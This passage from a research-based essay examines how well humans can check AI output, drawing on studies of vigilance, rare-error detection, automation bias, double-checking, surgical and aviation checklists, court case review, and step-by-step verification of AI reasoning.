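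The institution therefore has to restrain submissions as well. It can limit how many each person makes, as arXiv did in October 2026 with a maximum of two a month. People may respond by packing more into each one, which holds *V* steady while *L* rises. To address this, Naito would also score each submission on things anyone can count, such as pages and references, and attach a deterrent to those that score above a threshold. To show that such a deterrent is possible, Naito describes making a person with verified identity wait for hours, but doesn't recommend this because of the burden on people. In Naito's simulation, the whole package postpones overload by a median of three years compared with extra hiring and training alone. The advantage mostly disappears if submitters learn to get around the score within about six years.

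Nobody has calibrated this model against a real institution. Naito calls the basic condition an uncalibrated hypothesis, and the ranges in the simulation are assumptions. The analysis is also meant only for settings that meet four conditions at once:

- errors can cause severe or irreversible harm
- no mechanical test can settle whether an output is correct
- a human reviewer or an organization is accountable for the errors
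- anyone can submit, so output can grow faster than review capacity

Patent offices and scientific journals fit this description. The company with 200 reports a day may not, because it decides how many reports its AI writes. It still has to add up the hours that checking takes, but it can limit the growth by asking for fewer reports.

### Limits that more time does not remove

Hiring the seven evaluators would give the company enough hours. But four well-studied limits suggest that an evaluator's hours are not all the same, although the calculation treats them as if they were.

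**Working memory.** Luck and Vogel (1997), in *The Capacity of Visual Working Memory for Features and Conjunctions*, showed people a set of coloured squares for a tenth of a second, then another set about a second later, and asked whether anything had changed. People were nearly perfect with up to three squares and got steadily worse from four to twelve. Cowan (2001), in *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory*, reviewed many such experiments and put the limit at about four items. An expert may remember a whole standard contract clause as one item. But an evaluator who has to judge an agent's next action against six earlier constraints can't hold them all in mind, even with a longer deadline, so it helps to have the constraints written beside the action.

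**Attention over a watch.** In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in a shift. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had people watch a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and report the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that. Watching an AI agent work in real time is a rather similar job. Document review is less similar. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that people in vigilance experiments look for fleeting signals, whereas a radiologist's image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. A report also remains available, so although an evaluator may still tire, as Schipper did over an evening of judging, they can reread a paragraph.

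**Rare errors.** Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for a tool among other objects in cluttered pictures, much as an airport screener looks for a weapon in a bag. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. In other laboratory studies, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets when a tenth of the pictures or fewer contain one.

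*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites studies that found the same effect in trained professionals, including radiologists and airport screeners, and in drivers watching for hazards. In breast screening in North America, three or four women in every thousand have cancer. Serious errors in AI output can be almost as uncommon. Naito cites rates of 1.47% for invented content and 3.45% for omissions in medical summaries written by language models.

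People miss rare targets partly because they expect to find nothing, so they stop looking sooner and want stronger evidence before they report something. Their minds also wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked mind wandering in 60 people who searched for targets present in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most of the misses to it.

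Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven ways to reduce the effect. Forcing people to respond more slowly didn't help, which is fairly direct evidence that they didn't lack time. Having two people search together didn't help either. The only method that worked was inserting bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. This raised detection but also produced more false alarms. Rewards help somewhat, though in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* rarity affected performance more than reward did.

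All of these experiments used pictures, and it isn't obvious how far their results apply to text. Skimming a report for anything suspicious is close to visual search. Comparing each of ten references with its source is different, because it requires ten separate decisions and the checker can't stop early without knowingly skipping one. The effect is probably weaker when people check references this way, though that is a guess based on how the tasks differ.

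**Automation bias.** The AI's answer also influences the person checking it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested this with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the doctors given sound recommendations. All of the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, but this evidently wasn't enough to prevent the effect. The trial was small, and because the errors were planted, it doesn't show how often doctors go wrong when a model makes its own mistakes.

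This fits with a survey of 319 knowledge workers, cited by Celik and Al-Hashimi, in which people with more confidence in generative AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. The survey relied on self-reports and can't show whether the confidence or the lower effort came first.

### Why a more accurate AI can be harder to check

If people miss rare errors more often, then every improvement in an AI makes its remaining errors harder to catch. To illustrate with figures from Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, suppose an AI makes a serious error in 10% of its outputs and evaluators miss 16% of those errors, so 1.6% of the outputs go out with an error. If a better model makes errors in only 1% of its outputs and evaluators miss 30% of them, only 0.3% of the outputs go out with an error.

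So the better model is still much safer per output, even though the checking got worse. But the organization gets far less from its evaluators, who now catch seven errors in every thousand outputs they read, down from 84. If the organization responds to the better model by producing ten times as much, the total number of errors that get through nearly doubles.

People also put in less effort when the machine is good. In an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, which Collins discusses in *Human-AI collaboration*, recruiters judged résumés with AI systems of different quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and tended to follow its recommendations blindly. Those with a worse AI, which was right 75% of the time, stayed more alert and got better with practice. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites Lu and Tomlin, who find that a company's forecasting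 software may lead managers to put less effort into their own forecasts.

The economists Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon treat people's failure to check carefully as a problem of pay rather than laziness, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarizes their finding that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable.

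A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a careful check costs the evaluator $1 worth of effort, and it catches any error there is. The employer can't see whether the evaluator really checked, so it pays a bonus *B* whenever the final output turns out to be correct. An evaluator who approves everything unread still gets the bonus whenever the AI was right. Careful checking only pays off in the fraction *p* of cases where the AI was wrong, so the bonus has to satisfy

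*p* × *B* ≥ $1.

The bonus must be at least $10 if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, $100 if it is wrong 1% of the time, and $1,000 if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. The employer has to pay this on nearly every output, because nearly all of them are correct.

One alternative is to pay evaluators only for the errors they catch. The average cost then stays near $1 per output, but an evaluator could work carefully for weeks and earn nothing, and would have a good reason to report errors that aren't there. The employer could also remove the underlying problem by finding a way to see whether evaluators did the checking.

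According to Knowledge at Wharton, a rational manager who faces these costs might delay using the better AI, drop the human check and accept occasional failures, or even choose a less reliable AI that keeps people alert. Bastani and Cachon prefer AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, because evaluators then know where to look. Their result is theoretical and concerns people who respond to pay. Many nurses and editors check carefully for reasons that have little to do with bonuses, but according to the Wharton article, professional norms alone are unlikely to sustain this when the AI hardly ever fails.

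### How much a checker misses, and what a second checker adds

Nuclear engineers needed numbers for human error long before anyone checked AI output. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, set out a method known as THERP, which estimates how often plant workers make mistakes and how often somebody else fails to notice them. The final edition of 1983 includes these estimates for people who check the work of others:

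| Kind of check | Share of errors the checker misses |
| --- | --- |
| Routine check, with written materials | 10% |
| Routine check, without them | 20% |
| One-off check, when something has put the checker on alert | 5% |
| Check that involves active work, such as taking a measurement | 1% |
| Second check of a routine task | 50% |

These figures are rough. The handbook gives a range of 2% to 50% for the routine check with written materials. Swain and Guttmann derived their figures from related tasks and experience, and recommend them for comparing one arrangement with another. They also had in mind checks such as whether a valve is open, which is easier to judge than whether a report is accurate, so the 10% figure is probably optimistic for most AI output. The comparison between rows is more useful. A checker who has to measure something misses a tenth as many errors as one who looks over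 a routine job.

A later method, taught to staff of the US nuclear regulator in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (Kelly and Boring, 2009), adjusts such estimates for working conditions. It starts from a 1% chance that an operator fails to diagnose a problem. If the operator has barely enough time (up to about two thirds of what the job normally takes), the analyst multiplies this by ten. Low experience multiplies it by ten again, which brings the estimate to 100%. That figure should not be taken literally, but a rater with a tight time limit and an unfamiliar subject faces both conditions.

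The last number in the table is the most surprising. If one checker misses 10% of errors and a second, equally good checker works independently, together they should miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. With the handbook's figure of 50% for the second checker, they miss 5%, which is half of what one checker misses alone. The handbook does not lower the figure any further for a third checker.

In its general model, the handbook sorts the dependence between two people's work into five levels, from zero to complete. If *n* is the chance that the second person would fail when working alone, then under high dependence the chance that they fail after the first has failed is

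(1 + *n*) / 2.

For *n* = 10% this gives 55%, close to the figure in the table. One reason is that the second checker assumes the first did the check properly. Another is that the first may relax because somebody else will look. Shared training adds to the problem.

They may also work from the same wrong document. Kelly and Boring's course includes a 1991 accident involving a hospital patient who was about to receive radiation treatment for nose cancer. A physicist picked up a chart from beside the console and programmed the machine from it. The physicist and a resident physician then confirmed that the machine's printout matched the chart, but the chart belonged to another patient. They discovered this only because an observer asked, just as the treatment began, how long it would take. The resident said about a minute and a half, and the physicist said more than 400 seconds. Both had carried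 out the check correctly, but it couldn't have caught the error because neither had compared the chart with the patient.

Hospitals distinguish independent double checks from "primed" ones, in which the second person already knows what the first one found. Human Reliability's *Checking is important for everyday life* (2024), a consultancy's review of the research, concludes that priming makes the second checker more likely to confirm the answer and so catch fewer errors. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices recommends that two qualified people assess the question separately and compare conclusions only when both have finished. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019) notes that such checks may never be truly independent in hospitals. Intensive-care nurses have described practical obstacles, such as finding a colleague who is free.

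An evaluator who reads an AI's answer before forming an opinion is in much the same position as a second checker who has been told the first checker's result. Ideally, the evaluator would work out the answer first, but then the AI would save no time.

### When the checker knows less than the AI

Some answers are much easier to check than to produce. A student who can't integrate a function may still be able to check an AI's answer by differentiating it and comparing the result with the original function. In *Ascertaining Learning*, a paper on university mathematics, Osano (2026) contrasts easy, bounded checks like this with those that require nearly as much competence as doing the work. Osano concludes that students should delegate to AI only as much as they can verify independently. The same rule would suit employers, and many current uses of AI would break it.

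In physics, even experts now find it hard to do the work that checking requires. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems from specialists across theoretical physics, with the specialists' own solutions. A world expert in the right field could typically solve one in about a day or less without AI, but experts in neighbouring fields would need considerably longer. The researchers don't believe any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the set. They asked for numerical answers that nobody could guess, so that a program could grade them against the solutions.

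OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 problems right, for less than $3 each. At first its score looked lower because several more of its answers didn't match the specialists' solutions. The researchers took these back to the specialists, who found subtle errors in their own work. The corrected solutions matched Astra's answers in every one of these cases.

The grading program had worked perfectly, but the answer key contained mistakes, and such mistakes matter more as the AI improves. Suppose the key to a 50-problem test has four wrong answers. If a model solves 49 problems correctly, its answers will differ from the key on five, and in four of those cases the key will be wrong. A grader who trusts the key will report a score of 90% instead of 98%. If a weaker model gets half of the problems wrong, its answers will differ from the same key at least 25 times, nearly always because the model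 made a mistake. A grader can therefore treat the weaker model's mismatches as errors and seldom be wrong, but a mismatch from the stronger model is a reason to recheck the key.

TheoPhysEval probably isn't an isolated case. Experts who re-graded leading physics tests for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) also found broken evaluations. Chandra and colleagues had advantages that most evaluators lack, since their problems had short, definite answers and the people who wrote the solutions were available and willing to admit a mistake. An ordinary rater who sees an answer that differs from the reference has nobody to send it back to, and marks it wrong. Even Chandra and colleagues' answer key was not entirely independent of the kind of system it was meant to test, because some of the people who wrote the solutions had used AI tools to solve the problems.

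## Checklists and scoring rubrics

When evaluators miss errors, organizations often give them a checklist. It reminds tired or distracted evaluators what to check and has everyone check the same things in the same order. An empty box also shows that someone skipped a step. But a checklist doesn't give evaluators expertise or more time. A rater who knows no astrophysics still can't judge an item like "the physics is correct", and every item takes up some of the rater's limited time.

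Some checklist items are actions that anyone in the room can confirm, such as "The patient received antibiotics within the last hour." Others are judgments, such as "The answer is accurate and suitably cautious," which take as much knowledge to make with the list as without it. Lists of actions suit people who know how to do the job but might forget part of it.

A *rubric* is a list of criteria, often with points attached, that an evaluator uses to score an output. Most rubrics for AI output consist mainly of items that require judgment. The best-known evidence for checklists comes from surgery and aviation, where most items are actions to carry out, so it doesn't necessarily apply to these rubrics.

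### The surgical checklist

In 2007 and 2008, eight hospitals in eight cities, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, tested a 19-item surgical checklist from the World Health Organization (WHO). The surgical team goes through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the operating room. Most items are simple to confirm, such as the patient's identity, any known allergy and the sponge count.

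*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients who had surgery before their hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 who had it afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

Even after the change, the teams completed all six of the safety steps the researchers tracked for only 57% of patients, up from 34%. At one hospital they didn't complete all six for any patient in either period, yet complications there fell from 21.4% to 5.5%. Several habits had changed at that hospital, but antibiotics, one of the list's 19 items, probably accounted for most of the improvement. The share of patients who received them properly rose from 30% to 96%, and infections at the site of the operation fell from 20.5% to 3.6%.

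This was a before-and-after comparison without a control group, so something else might have improved in the same months. Haynes and colleagues also couldn't rule out that the teams did better because they knew they were in a study, although the results held up whether or not an observer was in the room.

A much larger test came from Ontario, where the health ministry required hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared three months of surgery before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months after, leaving a gap between the two periods. The data covered 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 procedures. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, which was not a statistically significant change, and the complication rate barely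 changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

Atul Gawande, a surgeon who led the development of the WHO checklist, replied in *When checklists work and when they don't* that the Ontario study was too small to distinguish the 9% reduction it measured from chance. Urbach and colleagues had already argued that a study of this size would have detected effects as large as those found earlier. Both points can be true, because the margin of error around the Ontario result runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. This range excludes anything close to the near-halving reported in 2009 but leaves room for a modest benefit, such as the 18% fall in deaths that Gawande cites from US veterans' hospitals, where surgical teams had a day of training along with the checklist.

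Gawande also objected that nobody knew whether the Ontario teams had really used the list. The hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but these figures were self-reported. Gawande compares this to a drug trial in which nobody knows whether the patients took the drug. In the UK, where hospitals also reported almost universal use, observers found that teams followed the list's critical elements in 9% of cases.

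Records from other hospitals give good reason to doubt Ontario's reported rate of 98%. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* compared medical records with video of 45 gynaecological operations. The teams had completed 89% of the checklist items according to the records, but only 47% according to the video. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates* found the form in 93% of patients' charts, but it was complete in only 22%. Nobody filmed the Ontario teams, so these studies don't prove that they skipped their lists, but the reported rate is very weak evidence of what they did.

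Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where staff completed the checklist in 39% of operations, and where the odds of death fell only for those patients. They explain that this is weak evidence for the checklist's benefit, because teams may skip it in emergencies, when patients are more likely to die anyway. Comparing AI outputs that got a full check with those that got a partial one would raise the same problem, because evaluators probably abandon the procedure most often on difficult outputs.

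Lucian Leape, a former surgeon who wrote an editorial on the Ontario study, thinks the province mistakenly saw the checklist as simple. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015), he says its real purpose is to make everyone in the room feel responsible for safety, which takes training and support. If Leape is right, some of the benefit won't transfer to AI oversight, because an evaluator who reads reports alone has no team to brief and no colleague who might speak up.

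### How pilots skip and merge items

Airline pilots have used checklists for far longer than surgeons, and federal rules require US airline crews to follow them. *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1990) describes what crews did with them in practice. Degani and Wiener observed 42 crews on 72 flights, and the crews didn't know the specific purpose of the observations.

On an airliner, one pilot normally reads out a checklist item and the other looks at the control and answers. Some pilots instead recited the list from memory. They touched the card without taking it from its slot, or took it out at night but didn't turn on a light to read it. Others called out several items at once and got back a string of answers. Often the pilot answering did so immediately, without looking at the control, while the one reading kept their eyes on the card, so neither pilot checked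 the control.

A Delta Air Lines flight crashed just after take-off from Dallas–Fort Worth because the crew had not extended the flaps and slats, the panels on the wings that add lift at low speed. The cockpit recording shows that they had done the checklist. The second officer called "flaps" and got the correct answer in less than a second, which left little time to look. Many of the pilots Degani and Wiener interviewed admitted they had looked at a control in the wrong position and seen it in the right one, because it had always been right before. Evaluators who have approved hundreds of good outputs in a row could easily look at a bad one and see it as good.

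Long lists made all of this more likely. One airline's list for a short-haul jet had 81 items between starting the engines and take-off, and pilots might go through it up to ten times a day. Two airlines that flew the Boeing 757 had lists of 50 and 13 items for the period on the ground. The shorter list left more of the monitoring to the plane's computers.

Swain and Guttmann's handbook, which Degani and Wiener cite, allows a rough estimate of what length costs. It puts the chance of missing any one item at 1 in 100 if the user can't mark items as done, and at 3 in 1,000 if they can. If slips are independent, the chance of missing at least one of *n* items is

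1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

For a 50-item list, the chance of forgetting at least one item is 39% without tick marks and 14% with them. For 13 items, it is 12% and 4%. Ticking items off therefore helps about as much as cutting the list by three quarters. This calculation counts only forgotten items, so it leaves out errors missed when someone ticks an item without checking it, as when a pilot answers "set" without looking.

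Some items end up on a checklist for reasons that have little to do with safety. Degani and Wiener found that managers used checklists as a "dumping site", adding an item after an incident to show that they had dealt with it. Each addition might be defensible, but pilots took the whole list less seriously as it grew.

### Fifty-five pages in four minutes

The Superior Court of Los Angeles County handles up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases. In a default judgment, the court may rule for the company claiming the debt because the defendant never responded. Defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases there, so the court's own review is usually the only check that could stop a faulty claim from leading to someone's wages being taken.

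*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) estimates that the court's staff attorneys spend four minutes on each case. In that time they have to verify more than a dozen requirements, and the case file averages about 55 pages. That leaves under 20 seconds per requirement, or a little over four seconds per page.

The researchers worked with the court's judges and attorneys to write detailed guidelines for the same kind of review. They then trained law students as annotators, who took an average of 14.1 minutes to apply the guidelines to a case, or around a minute per requirement. For 30,000 cases:

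- at 4 minutes each, the review takes 2,000 hours a year
- at 14.1 minutes each, it takes 7,050 hours a year

The court would need about three and a half times as much staff time to review the way the annotators did. However, the two timings come from different procedures. The court's figure is estimated from weekly caseloads and attorney hours, and covers experienced staff following the court's own routine. The annotators were new to the work and were labeling for research. An experienced attorney who followed the guidelines might take less than 14 minutes, but it's hard to see how anyone could follow them in four.

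The annotators reviewed 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had a major defect that should have blocked the judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over. At 30,000 cases a year, that is 1,200 judgments. They also found that the court should have reduced the amount in 10% of the cases and made the company correct its paperwork first in 32%.

The researchers drew about half of their cases from requests for judgment, before knowing the outcome. Unlike a sample of granted judgments, these cases can show how many bad requests the court caught. Six had a major defect, and the court rejected none of the six on the grounds the researchers examined.

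#### Did the annotators agree?

Three annotators reviewed each case independently and the majority decided. The table shows how often they agreed and the results of a later trial in which other law students did the review with or without an AI assistant.

| Requirement | Annotators' agreement | Cohen's kappa | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date of last payment is proven, and the claim is in time | 88% | 0.60 | 78% | 88% |
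| Evidence supports the balance owed | 92% | 0.50 | 86% | 95% |
| Evidence supports the debtor's address | 95% | 0.77 | 85% | 92% |
| Evidence shows who has owned the debt | 97% | 0.65 | 88% | 93% |
| Amount requested doesn't exceed the original complaint | 90% | 0.61 | 90% | 91% |
| File includes a contract or statement | 100% | – | 95% | 98% |
| File includes a valid sworn declaration | 100% | – | 97% | 99% |

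Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance. If *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected from people who answer at random but say "yes" equally often, then

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>).

For the balance owed, agreement of 92% and a kappa of 0.50 imply that chance agreement (*p*<sub>e</sub>) was 84%. It was this high because most files met the requirement. The annotators' agreement was halfway between chance and perfect, which is much less impressive than 92% sounds.

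The two requirements with 100% agreement have no kappa because the annotators passed every case. Their agreement is no evidence of whether they would have recognized a missing declaration.

These results also show how much work it takes to make a judgment checkable. To decide whether a claim is in time, the guidelines have annotators find the date of last payment in the complaint, find evidence for that date in a sworn declaration, and confirm that the company sued within four years. A careful non-lawyer could do most of this, even though the question sounds like one for a lawyer. But writing these steps took lawyers, judges and several rounds of revision, and the annotators still disagreed on this requirement more than on any other.

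#### The trial with 66 law students

Worledge and colleagues then gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and asked each to review 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. All worked through the requirements on a website. The researchers randomly assigned some to see an AI assistant's recommendation on each item, together with quotations from the case file. The software discarded any quotation that it couldn't find in the original documents, but the assistant could still misread the evidence.

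Students were right on about 88% of the requirements without the assistant and 5.3 percentage points more with it. With the assistant, they also spent 25.9% less time on each requirement, roughly 37 seconds instead of 49. The time savings were largest for facts that students had to search many pages to find.

The most valuable improvement does not show in the accuracy figures. Accuracy rose by only about one point on whether the amount requested exceeded the complaint. But each group reviewed 18 files with this defect, and the students without the assistant caught 11 while those with it caught 17. A few extra false alarms on good files nearly cancelled out this gain in the average. For defects serious enough to block a judgment, accuracy rose from 81% to 90%, but the number caught rose only from 8 to 9 out of 11. Most of that accuracy gain came from students rejecting fewer valid claims.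 Anyone who evaluates a checklist should therefore ask for the detection rate separately.

It is unclear how much of this applies to AI output. Companies and their lawyers prepared the case files, and an AI's errors may be harder to spot than a missing document. The participants were students in a single session, whereas court staff have months of practice and would use the assistant long enough to grow complacent. Worledge and colleagues also point out that even the students without AI had advantages over the court, including more time and an explicit checklist, which the court's standard routine lacks. Those students caught 8 of 11 major defects, but the study can't show how much the checklist contributed.

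When the trial's ten minutes ran out, the website marked any unfinished requirements as satisfied. That rule would be dangerous in real use, because requirements would be approved when reviewers ran out of time, and the records would look the same as if someone had checked them.

### Rubrics with thousands of criteria

HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, measures how well AI models answer questions about health. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of medical AI, it contains 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped to develop it. Physicians wrote the rubrics, which contain 48,562 different criteria, or roughly ten per conversation. A criterion might be that the answer tells the user to call an ambulance or asks how old the patient is.

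OpenAI's *PaperBench* (2025) tests whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Its rubrics break this task into 8,316 items, an average of 416 per paper. The papers' own authors helped validate the rubrics and, according to the acknowledgements, clarified their methods and shared additional materials. This suggests that a published paper doesn't always contain enough for an outsider to write a complete rubric.

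In both tests, a language model does the routine grading because people would take too long. If a physician needed 30 seconds per criterion, grading one model's answers to HealthBench would take about 405 hours, and physicians would have to repeat the work for every new model. For PaperBench, experts needed tens of hours to grade a single attempt at one paper. Breaking a large judgment into hundreds of small ones made the grading more consistent and easier to explain, but also infeasible for people to do routinely.

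People still write the criteria and test the AI grader. PaperBench compared its AI judge with human grades, and the best version had an F1 score of 0.83, where 1 would mean it identified exactly the same passes as the humans. This is good enough for comparing models on average, but it leaves a fair number of wrong grades on individual items. If a criterion is itself mistaken, even a perfect grader will repeat the mistake every time it applies that criterion.

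#### Adding up the points

Rubrics usually add up points, so strengths can make up for weaknesses. If a rubric for a question about chest pain has 20 equally weighted criteria, an answer that meets all of them except "tells the user to seek emergency care" scores 95%. The survey describes a related problem in real models on HealthBench, where the best average scores doubled within a year, but worst-case performance was a third lower, and models remained unreliable in emergencies and at asking for information they needed.

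In the Los Angeles guidelines, by contrast, each requirement has several parts, and a case that fails any part fails the requirement. Nothing else in the file can make up for a missing declaration, for example. The researchers also sorted the requirements by what a failure should lead to: rejection, a smaller judgment or an amended claim.

The drawback is that false alarms accumulate. If an evaluator has a 2% chance of wrongly failing each good item on a 14-item list, and the errors are independent, 25% of flawless outputs will fail at least one item (1 − 0.98<sup>14</sup>). This seems to have happened in the trial, where students without the assistant wrongly flagged 31% of the files that had none of the minor defects. A sensible compromise is to make a few critical items pass-or-fail and add up points for the rest.

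### Designing the list

The length of a checklist should depend first on the time available. The GlobalLogic rater with a ten-minute limit has about six minutes left after reading the two answers. At about a minute per item, as in Los Angeles, that is enough for about six items that require looking something up. A designer who wants twelve has to find more time, split the list between two people or drop half of it. Leape thinks safety programmes should have been required from the start to reduce people's workload. It would help here to have a weaker version of that rule, requiring anyone who adds an item to name one to remove.

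Each item should ask a yes-or-no question about one thing. "Is the summary accurate, complete and well organized?" contains three questions, so evaluators who disagree may be answering different ones. Each item also needs a "can't tell" option. Otherwise, evaluators who don't know the subject have to guess, and their guesses can't be told apart from informed answers in the data. Adding this option isn't sufficient, because evaluators may not use it. The Los Angeles annotators could answer "unclear" but did so only 11 times in 8,400, even though they often disagreed with each other. Items an evaluator hasn't reached should stay blank and never count as a yes.

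Degani and Wiener recommend that pilots respond with the actual value and not with "checked" or "set". A pilot who says "altimeters 30.10" has to look at the altimeter first. The same principle works for AI output:

| Weak wording | Better wording |
| --- | --- |
| Sources checked | Copy the sentence from the source that supports the main claim |
| The dose is correct | Write down the dose in the answer and the dose in the official leaflet |
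| The deletion is safe | Name the folder the agent will delete and the latest backup that contains it |

Each of the better versions takes longer to complete, so the list has to be shorter. In return, a supervisor can see whether the evaluator did the work, and can recheck a copied sentence in seconds. This works only if the evaluator finds the evidence independently. If the AI supplies the quotation, copying it doesn't show that the evaluator checked anything, although the quotation may still save them a search. Some judgments, such as whether an answer is too blunt for a frightened patient, can't be reduced to a lookup, and the list should send those items to somebody qualified to decide them.

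The most serious items should come first. Degani and Wiener recommend this even when another order is more convenient, because an interruption usually cuts off the end of a list. The filmed surgical teams went through the first two parts of their checklist in every operation, but did the last part in only 80%. The researchers who studied patients' charts point out that the last part also has no clear trigger, since it is meant to happen at some vague point before the surgeons leave. For an AI agent, a good trigger would be the moment before an irreversible action. Putting serious items first can also save time, because an evaluator who finds that an answer recommends a fatal dose can reject it without scoring its grammar.

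## Checking reasoning and actions step by step

*Step-by-step verification* divides up the AI's work, whereas a checklist divides up the evaluator's task. The evaluator judges each line of a solution, or each action in an agent's record, as well as the result. A person who could never have solved a problem may still notice that a step wrongly expands 2(3*x* − 7) to 6*x* − 7 instead of 6*x* − 14. A flagged step also shows where the work went wrong, which a verdict on the final answer doesn't. These advantages hold for a ten-line solution but weaken as the work gets longer.

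### How people labelled 800,000 steps

OpenAI tried step-by-step checking on a large scale when language models still wrote fairly short solutions. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), people checked solutions to mathematics problems that a version of GPT-4 had written one step per line. They marked each step as positive, negative or neutral (correct, but no nearer to the answer), and in the main phase they stopped at the first negative one. They produced 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions, about 11 per solution. If each label took 20 seconds, one person would have needed about three years of full-time work to produce them all. The researchers kept about 800,000 labels after removing quality-control questions and unfinished work.

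The step labels helped a reward model pick correct solutions. Lightman and colleagues trained one model on these labels and another only on whether final answers were correct, then used each to pick the best of 100 attempts at recent exam questions. The model trained on step labels picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for the other. The two models had learned from different sets of solutions, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both.

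The labellers worked in unusually good conditions. They had the correct final answer, and they had good reason to expect mistakes because 87% of the solutions in the main phase ended in a wrong answer. An evaluator who reviews good output rarely finds a mistake. Even so, the researchers had to screen labellers with 30 test questions and keep adding more during the work to catch those whose labelling got worse. The pass mark was 75% agreement with the researchers' labels.

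### What longer chains ask of annotators

Models now write much more before they answer. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 1,236 chains of reasoning that averaged 4,418 tokens (word fragments), or around 3,300 words, which take about 14 minutes to read at an average speed. The chains had so many steps that the researchers used GPT-4 to group them into sections, about 16 per chain, before people judged them. Three annotators with master's degrees or PhDs judged each chain, at a cost of about $15 per chain. More than a quarter of the sections were redundant, so the annotators spent a good part of their time on text that added nothing.

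Longer chains also undermine the rule of stopping at the first mistake. A model may now make an error and correct it twenty steps later, so an annotator has to read on to find out whether the error matters.

Checking harder material takes much longer still. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians judge 200 solutions to olympiad-level problems. Most had graduate training and all had the official solutions, yet judging 1,860 steps took over 500 hours, including three rounds of review, or about 16 minutes per step and two and a half hours per solution.

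Other projects have met the need for expertise in different ways. *LSR-Ben* (2026) used three annotators with degrees for each item and tested them beforehand. For *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), the researchers did the labelling themselves, led by winners of mathematics competitions. To save effort, they corrected labels that were already filled in, which is the kind of primed check hospitals try to avoid.

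Even qualified people often disagree about where an error is. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 22 graduate students in computer science to read records of failed agent tasks, which averaged 156 steps, and find the earliest step that introduced the decisive error. When two students read the same record, they chose the same step 40% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38% of the time. Two random choices would almost never match, so the students weren't guessing. They also knew that every record contained a failure, which an evaluator in ordinary use wouldn't know. Even so, a developer would often have fixed a different step depending on which student's answer they relied on.

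Some of this disagreement comes from the categories rather than the length. In *MR-Align* (2025), two PhD students sorted steps by type of reasoning, without judging whether the steps were correct. One took about 9 hours and the other about 12. Their labels were identical 51% of the time and matched 83% of the time under a looser standard.

When chains of reasoning get long enough, people stop trying to check every step themselves. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted reference labels for 120 chains containing 46,984 steps, an average of 392 per chain, and concluded that labelling them by hand "was not feasible". Instead, one AI model labelled the steps, other models independently labelled them again, and a person settled the remaining disagreements.

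### How false alarms and time add up

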